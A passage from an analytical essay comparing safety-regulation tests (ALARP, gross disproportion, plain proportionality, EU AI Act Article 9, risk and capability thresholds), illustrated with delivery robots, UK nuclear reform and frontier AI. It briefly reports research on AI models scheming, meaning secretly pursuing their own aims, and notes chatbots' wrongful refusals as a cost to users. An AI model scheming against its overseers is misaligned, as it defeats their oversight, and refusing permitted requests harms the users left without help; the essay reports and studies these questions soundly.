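| D: quiet hours only | 8 | 2.89 |
| E: switched off | 74 | 10 |

If the company compares each policy with the previous one, a factor of 3 requires policy C and a factor of 10 requires D. If it compares every policy with A, a factor of 3 is enough to require D. A factor of 10 would then require E, switching the robots off, because the ratio for E is exactly 10 and the company may refuse a policy only if its ratio is above 10.

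A regulator probably wouldn't require a plant to shut down unless the risk was intolerable. HSE told inspectors that operators can usually do more to reduce risk without shutting the plant, which suggests that it did not regard closure as an ordinary precaution. ONR expects a duty holder to stop operating a facility if the risk is intolerable, unless there is no safer alternative.

The ratios measured from A are lower because they are averages of the step-by-step ratios, weighted by the harm each step avoids. The step from A to B avoids a lot of harm at little cost, which partly offsets the high cost of the step from C to D. Whenever each further reduction in harm costs more than the one before, measuring from the starting point gives the later steps lower ratios, so the same factor requires more safety.

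HSE's hazardous installations guidance told inspectors to judge every option, or combination of options, against the same baseline case. It also said that a duty holder could not choose a much cheaper option if a more protective one was reasonably practicable. UKOPA uses a fixed baseline in its examples too. Replacing the rural pipeline with thicker pipe would cost £25,000 a year and prevent slightly more casualties than the slabs. UKOPA compares this option with the unprotected pipeline and calculates a ratio of 24.9. Compared with the slabs, the thicker pipe would cost another £15,625 a year for a very small extra benefit, and the ratio would be about 198.

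A fixed baseline prevents duty holders from using a cheap measure to avoid a better one. Without it, the robot company could adopt C and then refuse D, because D's ratio of cost to benefit measured from C is 8, which exceeds the factor of 3. But the company would be right that the extra £160,000 for D prevents only £20,000 more harm. The good value of the step to B is not a reason to pay more for the step to D.

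Under the fixed baseline, similar companies can also face different requirements. Suppose a competitor already slows its robots at crossings, so its baseline is B. Moving from B to D gives up £240,000 to avoid £50,000 of harm, a ratio of 4.8. With a factor of 3, the competitor may stop at C, while the company that started at full speed must go on to D. Requiring good practice first would remove the difference if slowing at crossings were already standard, because both companies would start from B. However, a new technology may not have such a standard.

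The result of a step-by-step comparison depends on which options the company considers. If nobody had thought of C, the company would compare D with B, and a factor of 5 would require D. With C on the list, the ratio for D is 8, so the same factor lets the company stop at C. ONR expects duty holders to document partial measures and combinations, which makes such omissions easier to notice. Its guide does not settle whether to compare options step by step or against a fixed baseline. ONR describes the usual test as weighing the sacrifice involved in "a further safety measure" against the resulting reduction in risk, which fits step-by-step comparison better. But it also expects duty holders to choose the safest option that is reasonably practicable, which fits a fixed baseline better.

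### Lost capability as a sacrifice

These ratios include all of the fleet's lost task value as a cost. HSE and ONR follow the courts in counting money, time and trouble, which covers some of that loss. UKOPA's copy of the draft checklist allows a duty holder to count continuing production losses, for example when a measure slows production. It does not allow an oil company to count oil that stays in the ground during work on a platform, because the company can extract it later. Similarly, the robot company could count the income from deliveries it loses for good, but not the full value of parcels that arrive a day late.

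The duty holder can't count losses that fall on other people. HSE's draft excluded costs to members of the public, and ONR excludes sacrifices outside the duty holder's undertaking. Suppose the robot company keeps a quarter of the fleet's task value as profit and its customers get the rest. Moving from C to D would then cost the company £40,000 instead of £160,000, and the ratio of cost to benefit would fall from 8 to 2. A factor of 3 would then require D even if each step were assessed separately.

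Leaving out customers' losses makes the test stricter, especially for products that are worth much more to users than they pay. A company that offers a free chatbot, for example, might lose almost no money by making it less useful. Danger to users does count, because HSE told inspectors to reduce a measure's benefits by any risk it transfers to other people, as far as the duty holder controls that risk. If a chatbot's wrongful refusals put users in danger, that would therefore reduce the benefit of a stricter filter, but the time a student lost because of a refusal would not count as a cost or reduce the benefit.

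HSE subtracts the duty holder's savings from the cost of a measure rather than adding them to the benefit. Suppose a measure costs £100,000, saves the company £20,000 in repairs and prevents £10,000 of injuries. HSE's method gives a cost-to-benefit ratio of 80 to 10, or 8. Adding the savings to the benefit would give 100 to 30, or 3.3, but it would also give repairs the same extra weight as injuries. The size of the company makes no difference. ONR ignores whether a duty holder can afford a measure, and so does HSE, according to slides from the Ministry of Defence (2019).

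The 2007 issue of Defence Standard 00-56, the British Ministry of Defence's standard for safety management, counted loss of defence capability as a cost, alongside money and other resources. A speed limit on an armoured vehicle might cost no money but leave its crew unable to do their job. The ministry can reasonably call this its own sacrifice, because it operates the vehicle and needs what the vehicle can do. The ministry's 2019 slides use the ordinary formula of money, time or trouble, and include the cost of operating a safety measure as well as installing it.

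A private AI company is in a different position, since most of the people who would miss a capability are its customers. The company might argue that its model matters to medicine or national security. ONR does not weigh national considerations of this kind, such as "defence of the realm" or the need for decarbonisation, because it believes it has no authority to judge them. If AI regulators took the same approach, someone else, probably the government, would have to decide how much to count those benefits.

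### Proposals to apply ALARP to AI

AI researchers have proposed ALARP for both code-writing and general-purpose models. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues recommended it as a basis for choosing safeguards for Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote computer code. They rated each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The hazard that Codex would write biased code scored 2B, which they classed as unacceptable. They expected controls such as usage policies and blocking some outputs to reduce it to 2C, where senior managers would decide whether to accept it. These classes resemble HSE's bands, but the researchers used descriptive categories because they often lacked the data to calculate risks.

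Some of their controls would have made Codex less capable. For example, they suggested limiting its ability to write helper functions, the small routines that larger programs use, to make it harder for hostile groups to build weapons systems with it. They rated this hazard catastrophic but improbable because Codex could solve only narrow, tightly specified problems at the time, so the rating would not apply to a more capable model.

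Khlaaf and colleagues described ALARP as balancing safety benefits against "the actual costs to implement". That description is closer to an ordinary cost-benefit test than to gross disproportion, and it leaves open whether lost performance is one of the costs.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) keeps the gross disproportion test and proposes that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, use it in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Under the proposal, a developer might deploy a model once reducing its risks further would require a sacrifice grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

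They give the example of a model whose training data includes information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The dataset is too large for the developer to remove all of this information, so the developer trains the model on people's ratings of its answers, then adds more safety training to deal with the harmful answers that remain. The developer may have to accept that training on ratings also makes the model more likely to flatter its users. By HSE's reasoning about transferred risks, any harm from the flattery should reduce the benefit the developer claims for the training.

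Feakins and colleagues turn to ALARP partly because an existential catastrophe seems infinitely severe, so that even a negligible chance of one would overwhelm a risk assessment. The disproportion formula doesn't solve this problem. Any finite cost divided by an infinite benefit is zero, so a developer could never refuse a measure that reduced the chance of catastrophe, whatever the disproportion factor. To use the formula, a developer would need a finite value for the harm and an estimate of its probability. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for systems as uncertain as frontier AI. They also find that frontier AI still lacks the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements, so a developer couldn't simply follow good practice instead.

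## The case for plain proportionality between cost and risk

Supporters of plain proportionality want a disproportion factor of 1 for every risk, mainly because money spent on safety has other uses. At HSE's value of £2,264,000 for a death at work, a factor of 10 might require a duty holder to spend up to £22.6 million for each death it prevents. If a hospital could prevent a death for £2,264,000, the same money would prevent ten deaths there.

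A company that refuses a safety measure may pay the savings to its shareholders, so the money wouldn't automatically go to a hospital. The argument is stronger when the people at risk also pay for their protection. If the neighbours of a power station buy its electricity, a factor of 10 could make them pay up to £10 for safety they value at £1.

A government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton applied this reasoning to the nuclear industry in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*. In one of its examples, the builders of the HS2 railway spent £100 million on a tunnel to protect a colony of 300 rare bats, or more than £300,000 per bat. By comparison, a grant of £180,000 paid for a charity's horseshoe bat programmes across the whole country, including a site in Devon with over 1,100 bats. But the tunnel resulted from wildlife law, which gives developers much less room to object to the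 cost than ALARP does. The example is evidence that safety money can be misallocated, but not that gross disproportion is the cause.

Not carrying out an activity can also harm people. The taskforce estimated that one reactor at Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in Somerset, will generate about 12 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Generating that much from gas would produce about 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions, and the pollution would damage people's health. If a safety measure delays the reactor by a year and gas fills the gap, supporters of plain proportionality would count this damage against the measure.

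With a factor of 1, the delivery robot company would choose policy B, under which the robots slow down at crossings. B's task value minus its expected harm is £920,000 a year, compared with £900,000 for A (full speed), £870,000 for C (walking pace near people) and £730,000 for D (quiet hours only). The company would choose B whether it started from A or B, and whether or not it had considered C. At higher factors, its choice could depend on where it started and whether it had considered C.

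### How ALARP can become a ratchet

The taskforce accepted that ALARP can work well, but argued that in the nuclear industry it has sometimes become a "ratchet" that demands ever lower risks for negligible benefits. One example was ONR's target for the radiation dose that a nuclear site may give to someone outside it. ONR started from the yearly risk of death that HSE treats as broadly acceptable, 1 in a million. It then applied the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation carries some risk and that the risk is proportional to the dose. In this model, each millisievert (mSv) of radiation adds 0.005% to a person's chance of dying from cancer, so

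target dose = 0.000001 ÷ 0.00005 per mSv = 0.02 mSv a year

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv of radiation a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. A transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv, four times the yearly target.

The legal limit for the public is 1 mSv a year. The target was meant only to help inspectors decide when to stop asking for improvements, but the taskforce found that inspectors and duty holders treated it as something to achieve. In 2006 the regulator lowered its dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the risk had hardly changed. Operators who had reduced their doses therefore faced a stricter target.

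Good practice can become stricter in a similar way. If the newest plant has an extra safety feature, inspectors may expect the next plant to have it too, even if the risk is no greater. Duty holders often agree because they expect adding the feature to take less effort than justifying its absence. They rarely work out whether it is worth the money, since most ALARP arguments in the industry are qualitative.

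### The ventilation filters and the fuel pool

Two of the taskforce's case studies concern the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a design that Hitachi-GE submitted for British approval. During the assessment, the company added high-efficiency filters to the ventilation of the radioactive waste building and the fuel handling area. The taskforce called the change expensive and put the reduction in emissions at one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

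If this refers to the public limit of 1 mSv, the filters reduced the dose by 0.0001 mSv a year. Under the linear model, that lowers a person's risk of death by 1 in 200 million, which is worth about 1p a year at HSE's current value for preventing a death. Even if a million people each received the full reduction, the total benefit would be worth only about £11,000 a year.

The other dispute was over the spent fuel pool, which Hitachi-GE had put on the reactor's operating deck, as is standard for boiling water reactors. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing a 30-centimetre limit on lifting at Sizewell B, which has a fundamentally different design. The alternatives included a second lifting system, major changes to the building, and a ramp that needed a 230-metre structure. Some would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, but the dispute had taken significant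 time and money.

These cases are better evidence of over-caution than of a fault in the law. The taskforce called the alternatives to the fuel pool grossly disproportionate, so Hitachi-GE could refuse them under the existing test. The filters could probably be refused too. Even if the test required spending up to 10 times the benefit, a benefit of £11,000 a year would justify only about £110,000 a year, and regulators' rule of thumb for very small risks is a factor close to 1. To show that the gross disproportion test is too strict, the taskforce would need examples of measures that cost perhaps two to five times the harm they prevent.

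Duty holders can also win such arguments under the present law. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months on one programme by pressing for proportionate earthquake protection. A supporter of reform could reply that few duty holders will risk arguing while nobody knows what counts as "gross".

### Recommendation 8 and "a desirable activity"

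In Recommendation 8, the taskforce asked the government to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is "proportionate". It argued that other countries don't use gross disproportion and that British judges have disagreed about it, and it cited Lord Mance's objection.

The new test would have six criteria: the nature of the hazard; its likelihood; how many people it could hurt and how badly; the cost, time and difficulty of the measure; any relevant guidance from ministers or the regulator; and whether the measure "might prevent a desirable activity from taking place". The last criterion also covers measures that would allow the activity only on a smaller scale or in a different way.

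The recommendation includes no disproportion factor and no method for weighing the criteria against each other. A court could still require a measure that costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents, especially if an accident could kill many people. The proposed test is therefore more lenient than the present one, but it isn't equivalent to using a factor of 1.

The criterion about desirable activities may matter more than dropping the word "gross". The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), guidance written with regulators and the nuclear industry, confirms that only the duty holder's own risk and sacrifice count towards ALARP. Suppose again that the robot company keeps a quarter of the fleet's task value and its customers get the rest. Moving from B to C then costs the company £20,000 and avoids £30,000 of harm, so the company must move to C even at a factor of 1. Plain proportionality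 lets it stop at B only if its customers' £60,000 loss also counts.

AI developers would benefit from this criterion, because their safeguards often restrict what their products can do for users. But someone would have to decide which activities are desirable, and most companies will consider their own desirable.

### The government's response

In March 2026, the UK government promised in *Building our nuclear nation* to make regulations under section 15 of the 1974 Act clarifying what proportionality means. It said it would take the taskforce's suggestions into account, but did not commit to adopting them. It also promised to define "grossly disproportionate" to help nuclear employers, so it may keep that standard rather than replace it.

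The government planned to consult industry and trade unions in summer 2026 and finalise any changes by the end of the year. It promised that no option it took forward would reduce protection for workers or the public. That is hard to reconcile with plain proportionality. The present test may require a measure that costs twice as much as the harm it prevents, while a factor of 1 would not. Dropping that measure would leave someone less safe. The government could keep its promise by removing only measures with no real safety benefit, but the existing test doesn't require those anyway.

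The government also asked its expert panel on tolerability to consider whether ONR should normally treat a broadly acceptable risk as already ALARP. The panel is due to report by June 2026. It would not review the linear model, the legal dose limits or HSE's risk boundaries for other industries, so its findings would not change the framework for a robot or AI company. Separately, the government plans to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth, which ONR does not currently consider.

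### What had changed by late 2026

ONR's draft revisions to its safety principles, published on 27 July 2026, would rename its "Basic Safety Objectives" as "Regulatory Focus Levels" to make clear that they are not targets for duty holders. They would also raise the level for people outside a site from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year. In the linear model, 0.1 mSv carries a risk of 5 in a million, which is five times the boundary of broadly acceptable risk that ONR still uses. ONR based the proposed figure on potential doses around nuclear sites and on how accurately people can measure them. Operators in Canada and Japan typically plan for 0.1 to 0.3 mSv, so the proposed level is at the cautious end of their range.

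Under the Office for Nuclear Regulation's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), inspectors should not seek improvements when the risk is below the new levels, as long as the estimate of the risk is credible. The duty holder would still have to do whatever is reasonably practicable. The regulator left the interpretation of gross disproportion to its separate guide on ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable).

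ONR was still waiting for the panel's findings when it published the draft. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported a Centre for British Progress assessment that some of the government's clarifications on risk were more than 90 days late by the end of September. The assessment found significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations. In November, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reported that the government still aimed to finish the overhaul by the end of 2027. Gross disproportion remains the test until new regulations or a higher court change it.

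ONR has made some changes that need no legislation. In September it published a policy on good practice, advising inspectors that useful examples can come from other industries. World Nuclear News reported in *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) that ONR had also told the Chancellor it had revised its guidance on safety cases and set up a forum of chief executives to tackle behaviour that causes unnecessary delay. These changes address the over-caution in the taskforce's two reactor cases more directly than a new legal test would.

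### The American proposal

The United States may go further than Britain. A 2025 executive order signalled a move away from the linear model and from the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which ONR considers broadly equivalent to ALARP. In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed removing ALARA from its radiation rules.

Plain proportionality requires more of operators than removing ALARA would. At a factor of 1, an operator whose doses are already below the legal limit must still spend £1 to prevent £2 of harm. If ALARA were removed and only the dose limit remained, the operator could refuse.

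The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, also wants lighter rules for very low doses. According to World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026), it complains of a "double standard" because governments regulate even the smallest planned dose from human activities but not the doses people get from food, the environment and flights. The comparison helps to show how small the doses are, but people who live near a power station may not have chosen to, unlike passengers who choose to fly.

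### Critics of the reforms

In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex object that the taskforce took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. They say it never compared nuclear power with alternatives, which they consider generally cheaper and faster to build, and did not properly discuss rare but very severe accidents. A comparison with wind power is necessary to support the claim that people suffer when a reactor is late, because the delay would do much less harm if wind farms rather than gas supplied the missing electricity. The comparison isn't needed to decide whether a ventilation filter is worth its price.

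Stirling and Johnstone also complain that readers can't easily check the evidence for the taskforce's criticism of ALARP. Campaign groups had already objected, in *Further comments from non-government organisation members of the ONR-NGO Forum* (2025), that the taskforce claimed in its interim report to have evidence but presented none. The taskforce added case studies to its final report but left out references to the material behind them, partly so that people would speak openly. Readers can check the figures on radiation doses, but would need more detail to judge whether the filters or the fuel pool were typical cases.

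Lawyers at 39 Essex Chambers raise a different concern in *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026), arguing that describing caution as inefficiency changes the baseline against which regulators judge what is proportionate. They regard caution as a basic principle of nuclear law because an accident could be catastrophic. They also warn that stronger direction from ministers could threaten regulators' independence and give opponents grounds to challenge decisions in court. The taskforce could answer that the baseline had already moved toward more caution, as when the regulator lowered its dose targets without new evidence of risk.

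Trade unions may have more to say when the government consults them. The British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear* reports that Prospect, which represents inspectors, told Parliament that funding cuts had left its members in "fire-fighting mode", without time to give advice or build relationships. If overworked inspectors make rigid demands because they have no time to discuss alternatives, hiring more of them might reduce over-caution without changing the law.

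When campaigners asked about ALARP at a meeting in May 2026, the UK government replied that Britain would continue to follow the International Atomic Energy Agency's standards. Britain could hardly keep this promise if it copied the American proposal, because those standards include ALARA. But they don't include gross disproportion, so the government could still adopt Recommendation 8.

### Applying the argument to AI

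Nuclear regulators can measure radiation and convert a dose into an approximate risk of death, although scientists still argue about the risk from very low doses. AI developers have no comparable conversion for most serious harms. They can count how often a filter blocks dangerous requests in a test, but they can't convert that count into the probability that someone will use the model to cause a disaster.

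Plain proportionality is sensitive to errors in such estimates. If the robots' true expected harm were ten times the figures in the table, the best policy would be D instead of B. If it were a tenth of those figures, the best policy would be A. A supporter of plain proportionality can answer that the company should include this uncertainty in its calculation. With a 20% chance that the harm is ten times larger and an 80% chance that the table is right, the expected harm is 2.8 times the original figure. Policy C then has the highest net value, even with no extra weight given to safety.

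That answer depends on the company judging its own ignorance honestly, and its incentives may differ from a nuclear operator's. The taskforce blamed over-caution partly on near-monopolies in the nuclear industry, which have little financial reason to challenge expensive demands. An AI company with strong competitors loses customers if its model refuses too many requests, so it has more reason to underestimate the risk. It might still be over-cautious about harms that attract bad publicity, since the news rarely covers users who miss out on help.

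Under its draft principles, ONR would stop seeking improvements only where the estimate of a low risk is credible. Where the hazard is high or the risk is uncertain, its inspectors may concentrate on what could go wrong rather than how likely it is. A developer that could not support its estimate of the chance of catastrophe would therefore gain little by claiming that the chance was small.

Plain proportionality is easier to apply to harms that happen often. A company with thousands of delivery robots can count falls and broken windows, compare the counts with its forecasts and change the robots' speed limit if the forecasts were wrong. It can't learn the probability of a rare disaster this way, because years without one are compatible with very different levels of risk.

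## The case for fixed limits and for reducing harm as far as possible

Under both gross disproportion and plain proportionality, a company may skip a safety measure if it would lose enough by adopting it. Some critics instead want companies to reduce harm as far as possible. Others want a fixed limit on harm that a company may not exceed, however much it loses by staying within it.

Supporters of either rule can argue that if it is wrong to injure a pedestrian for profit, a larger profit doesn't make it right. Under either rule, companies also can't justify harm by citing costs, so they have no reason to exaggerate them, and inspectors don't have to put a price on a life.

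### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring providers of "high-risk" AI systems to reduce risk as far as possible. These systems include AI for sifting job applications, marking exams and running power grids. *Article 9*, in the current text on the European Commission's website, requires providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must eliminate or reduce these risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and control any they can't eliminate. The remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable".

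These conditions don't mention cost, but other parts of Article 9 are less strict. Paragraph 3 limits the article to risks that a provider may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Paragraph 4 mentions "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the requirements. A provider could argue that Article 9 doesn't cover a risk it can reduce only at ruinous expense, because it can't reasonably mitigate that risk.

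The drafting history partly undermines that argument. The Commission's 2021 proposal required reduction "as far as possible". In 2023 the European Parliament proposed "as far as technically feasible" instead, and wanted the remaining risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) urged the negotiators to accept an approach like Parliament's. The final Act includes Parliament's "technically feasible" but leaves "reasonably" out of the test for remaining risk. Article 9 also omits Parliament's proposal to weigh safety measures against a system's benefits. The word "reasonably" in paragraph 3 of that article came from the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

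No provider has to comply with Article 9 yet, because an amendment postponed the duty just before it was due to start in August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The same amendment took machinery out of the direct scope of these rules, as the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. Delivery robots would probably count as machinery, so a company running them in the EU would instead have to follow any AI requirements that the Commission adds under the machinery regulation. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the Commission's power to add them. Delivery robots can still serve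 as an example of what the wording of Article 9 would require.

### The medical device precedent

European law also requires manufacturers of medical devices to reduce risks "as far as possible". In 2010 the Commission objected to a standard, ISO 14971, that treated this phrase as similar to ALARP and so let manufacturers consider cost. The standards body then clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce every risk as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations".

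According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, the organisations that certify devices responded that it was no longer clear how much risk reduction was enough for a device to go on sale, and some consultants told manufacturers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. In practice, a manufacturer can now demonstrate that it has reduced risks as far as possible by showing that its measures are "state of the art", which Fraser and Bello y Villarino think means something close to current good practice in the industry.

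They expect the same to happen with AI. Companies can always add one more safeguard, so they need some reason to stop, and what large technology firms do may become that reason. In 2023, for example, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it accepted, because it feared losing ground to OpenAI. If other companies treat Google's practice as the state of the art, one firm's commercial decision could lower the standard for all of them. Technical standards bodies could set the standard instead, but they consist largely of industry insiders and have little experience of human rights.

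Fraser and Bello y Villarino also argue that cost matters to the public, because patients lose a useful device if safety measures make it too expensive to sell. They prefer an open judgement about costs and benefits, weighted towards safety, and suggest reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) as a compromise.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino's evidence shows that a strict rule confused manufacturers and encouraged some to hide their reasoning, but not whether devices became safer or more dangerous. A defender of the strict rule could add that companies also manipulate cost estimates when the law lets them use cost as an excuse. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that the strict wording may discourage companies from settling every uncertainty in their own favour.

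### What "feasible" could mean for the robots

Taken literally, reducing harm as far as possible means switching the robots off (policy E), which is feasible. A supporter of Article 9 can reply that the article requires risk reduction through the "design and development" of a system, so there must still be a system. If the robots must still deliver parcels, the company would have to choose D, under which they go out only in quiet hours. But if the company described their purpose as daytime delivery, D would not serve that purpose, and C, under which they slow to walking pace near people, would be enough.

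Medical device law, unlike Article 9, defines "as far as possible". Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as they can "without adversely affecting the benefit–risk ratio". This prevents absurd results, such as a surgical tool too weak to cut. But "ratio" can be read in two ways. Read literally, it is each policy's task value divided by its expected harm, which is 10 for A, 16 for B, 30 for C and 74 for D. The ratio improves at each step, so the company would have to go on to D. If "ratio" loosely means benefit minus harm, the best policy is B, and reducing risk further makes the balance worse.

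| Meaning of "as far as possible" | Policy required |
|---|---|
| As far as physically possible | E: switched off |
| While the robots still deliver parcels | D: quiet hours only |
| While the robots still deliver in the daytime | C: walking pace near people |
| Without lowering benefit divided by harm | D: quiet hours only |
| Without lowering benefit minus harm | B: slow at crossings |
| As far as current industry practice | Whatever competitors do |

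So a rule meant to exclude cost can still allow providers to consider it, depending on how "feasible" is interpreted. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) goes further and interprets Article 9 as a form of ALARP, under which providers may stop when further reduction would be "grossly disproportionate to the benefits". Article 9 doesn't contain those words, and he supports the point by citing an article about investment risk rather than a court or regulator. His interpretation would make the duty workable, but European courts may not adopt it.

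Article 9 also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, which could still stop a provider that has done everything feasible. But it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Teichmann notes that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, and expects standards bodies and regulators to work them out over time.

### Fixed limits on harm

A numerical limit would make the robot company's obligation clear. If expected harm may not exceed £50,000 a year, the company must adopt C, even though it loses £80,000 compared with B. A limit of £5,000 would force it to switch the robots off. But a limit of £100,000 would let the company keep its robots at full speed, even though slowing them at crossings would avoid £40,000 of harm at a cost of £20,000. Rules in many industries address this weakness by also requiring companies to reduce risks below the limit as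 far as is reasonably practicable, as the British tolerability framework does.

Koessler and colleagues collected limits from other industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the levels regulators consider acceptable range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. A British limit for transporting dangerous substances treated 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels put the boundary at 1 in a billion.

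Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have systematically compared costs and benefits. Shipping regulators did, using airline revenues to estimate how much benefit society should receive for each death it accepts, then applying the result to ships. A regulator can therefore consider cost when choosing a fixed limit, even if companies can't later use cost to justify exceeding it.

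### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold for AI might limit how many percentage points a model can add to the probability of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. A capability threshold instead specifies something the model can do, such as giving useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, and requires extra safeguards once it can do so. For the delivery robots, a maximum number of injuries a year would be a risk threshold, and a rule that any robot able to exceed 10 km/h needs a remote operator would be a capability threshold. An inspector can easily measure a robot's top speed, but the number of injuries also depends on the streets and the people in them.

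Koessler and her co-authors consider risk thresholds better in principle because they concern the harm itself. A company that sets one in advance can't later decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. It can also use the same units for different dangers, whereas capability thresholds for hacking and biology might accidentally allow very different levels of risk.

The main difficulty is estimating the risk. AI developers have few past incidents to learn from, and governments hold much of the information about potential attackers. A threshold also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. One precaution is to use different assessors for each step of an attack, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it, so that no assessor controls the final figure.

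Koessler and her co-authors therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, work out which capabilities would push the risk above them, and then rely mainly on capability thresholds. Relying on capability thresholds makes everyday decisions easier, but an error in the risk estimate will put the capability threshold in the wrong place. They want both kinds of risk threshold, direct and indirect, to inform decisions but not determine them. For example, crossing one might require a company to notify its regulator or run more tests.

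Where a danger already exists, the usual preference is to limit the extra risk that a model creates, which depends on the baseline used for comparison. If the baseline includes competitors' models, every company can justify behaving recklessly by saying that the others will. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each new model adds little risk compared with the last while the total keeps rising.

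### The EU code of practice and the search for numbers

Since August 2025, the AI Act has imposed separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Under the code, developers of models that pose "systemic risk", or large-scale harm, commit to specifying criteria for acceptable risk and checking whether each model meets them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, they must then use the result to decide whether to proceed with developing the model, selling it or allowing its use.

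The code also requires a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin should allow for models becoming more capable after assessment, tests that miss some abilities, and users who get round safeguards. They find that developers' own thresholds often omit one. Developers may express a risk in words, such as "moderate", or as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) adds that developers will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, so Fraser and Bello y Villarino's worry about who defines it also applies here.

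Research in 2026 has mostly explained how to reach numerical limits rather than proposing particular ones. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) sets out what researchers would need to replace verbal descriptions of unacceptable cyber risk with a quantitative model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report from September, found that existing AI thresholds were still largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Its example is "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which identifies a real concern but is too vague to enforce consistently.

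Article 9 requires numbers only for testing. Providers of high-risk systems will have to test them against "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. A provider might, for instance, set a maximum error rate for a system that marks exams, but it couldn't test for a rare disaster this way.

### When the harm is catastrophic or its probability is unknown

Ratio tests work worst for a harm that could kill everyone. Treating extinction as infinitely bad makes every measure against it compulsory, and a finite value hardly helps. At HSE's £2,264,000 per death, preventing the deaths of eight billion people would be worth about £18 quadrillion. Reducing the probability of extinction by one in a million would be worth £18 billion, and with a disproportion factor of 10 a developer might have to spend £181 billion on it. HSE meant its figure for small risks to individuals, but any value that reflected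 the scale of the loss would lead to similar demands.

Someone could therefore justify almost any sacrifice by describing a barely possible route to extinction. The same reasoning can support the opposite conclusion. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of helping to stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, restricting it looks too risky.

Nobody can calculate the ratio of cost to benefit without knowing the probability. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion. If it reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million, its cost is about 0.06 times its benefit, and the developer must adopt it even at a factor of 1. If it reduces the chance by one in a billion, its cost is about 55 times its benefit, and the developer may refuse it even at a factor of 10.

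Tests of current models don't show which figure is right. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced the risk of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. That is a large improvement, but nobody knows how much it changes the probability of catastrophe.

With a hard upper limit on risk, a developer doesn't have to judge how bad extinction would be. But if the law requires the probability of a catastrophe to stay below one in a million a year, the developer still has to know that probability. The limit also has to account for the number of models, because a hundred models with independent one-in-a-million risks have a combined risk of about 1 in 10,000. A capability threshold doesn't require knowing the probability, but it may then be far too strict or too loose.

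### Precaution without probabilities

The precautionary principle is to err on the side of caution when a new technology poses uncertain risks. Teichmann sees it in the AI Act's outright bans, such as the one on social scoring by governments. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want companies to resolve uncertainty in favour of precaution. Under such a rule, a developer can't use its ignorance as a reason to do nothing about a risk. But the principle doesn't specify how plausible a danger must be or how much caution is enough. Taken literally, it could forbid both releasing a model that might cause a disaster and withholding a model that might prevent one.

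In robust decision making, a more specific method from climate and disaster planning, planners test each option against many possible futures instead of relying on one estimate. Ziosi and her co-authors mention it as a possible but largely untested method for AI. One way to apply it to the robots is to suppose that the true harm is smaller or larger than the company estimated. For each case, the company would then calculate how far each policy's net value (task value minus harm) falls below that of the best available policy, in thousands of pounds a year.

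| Policy | Harm a tenth as large | Harm as estimated | Harm ten times as large |
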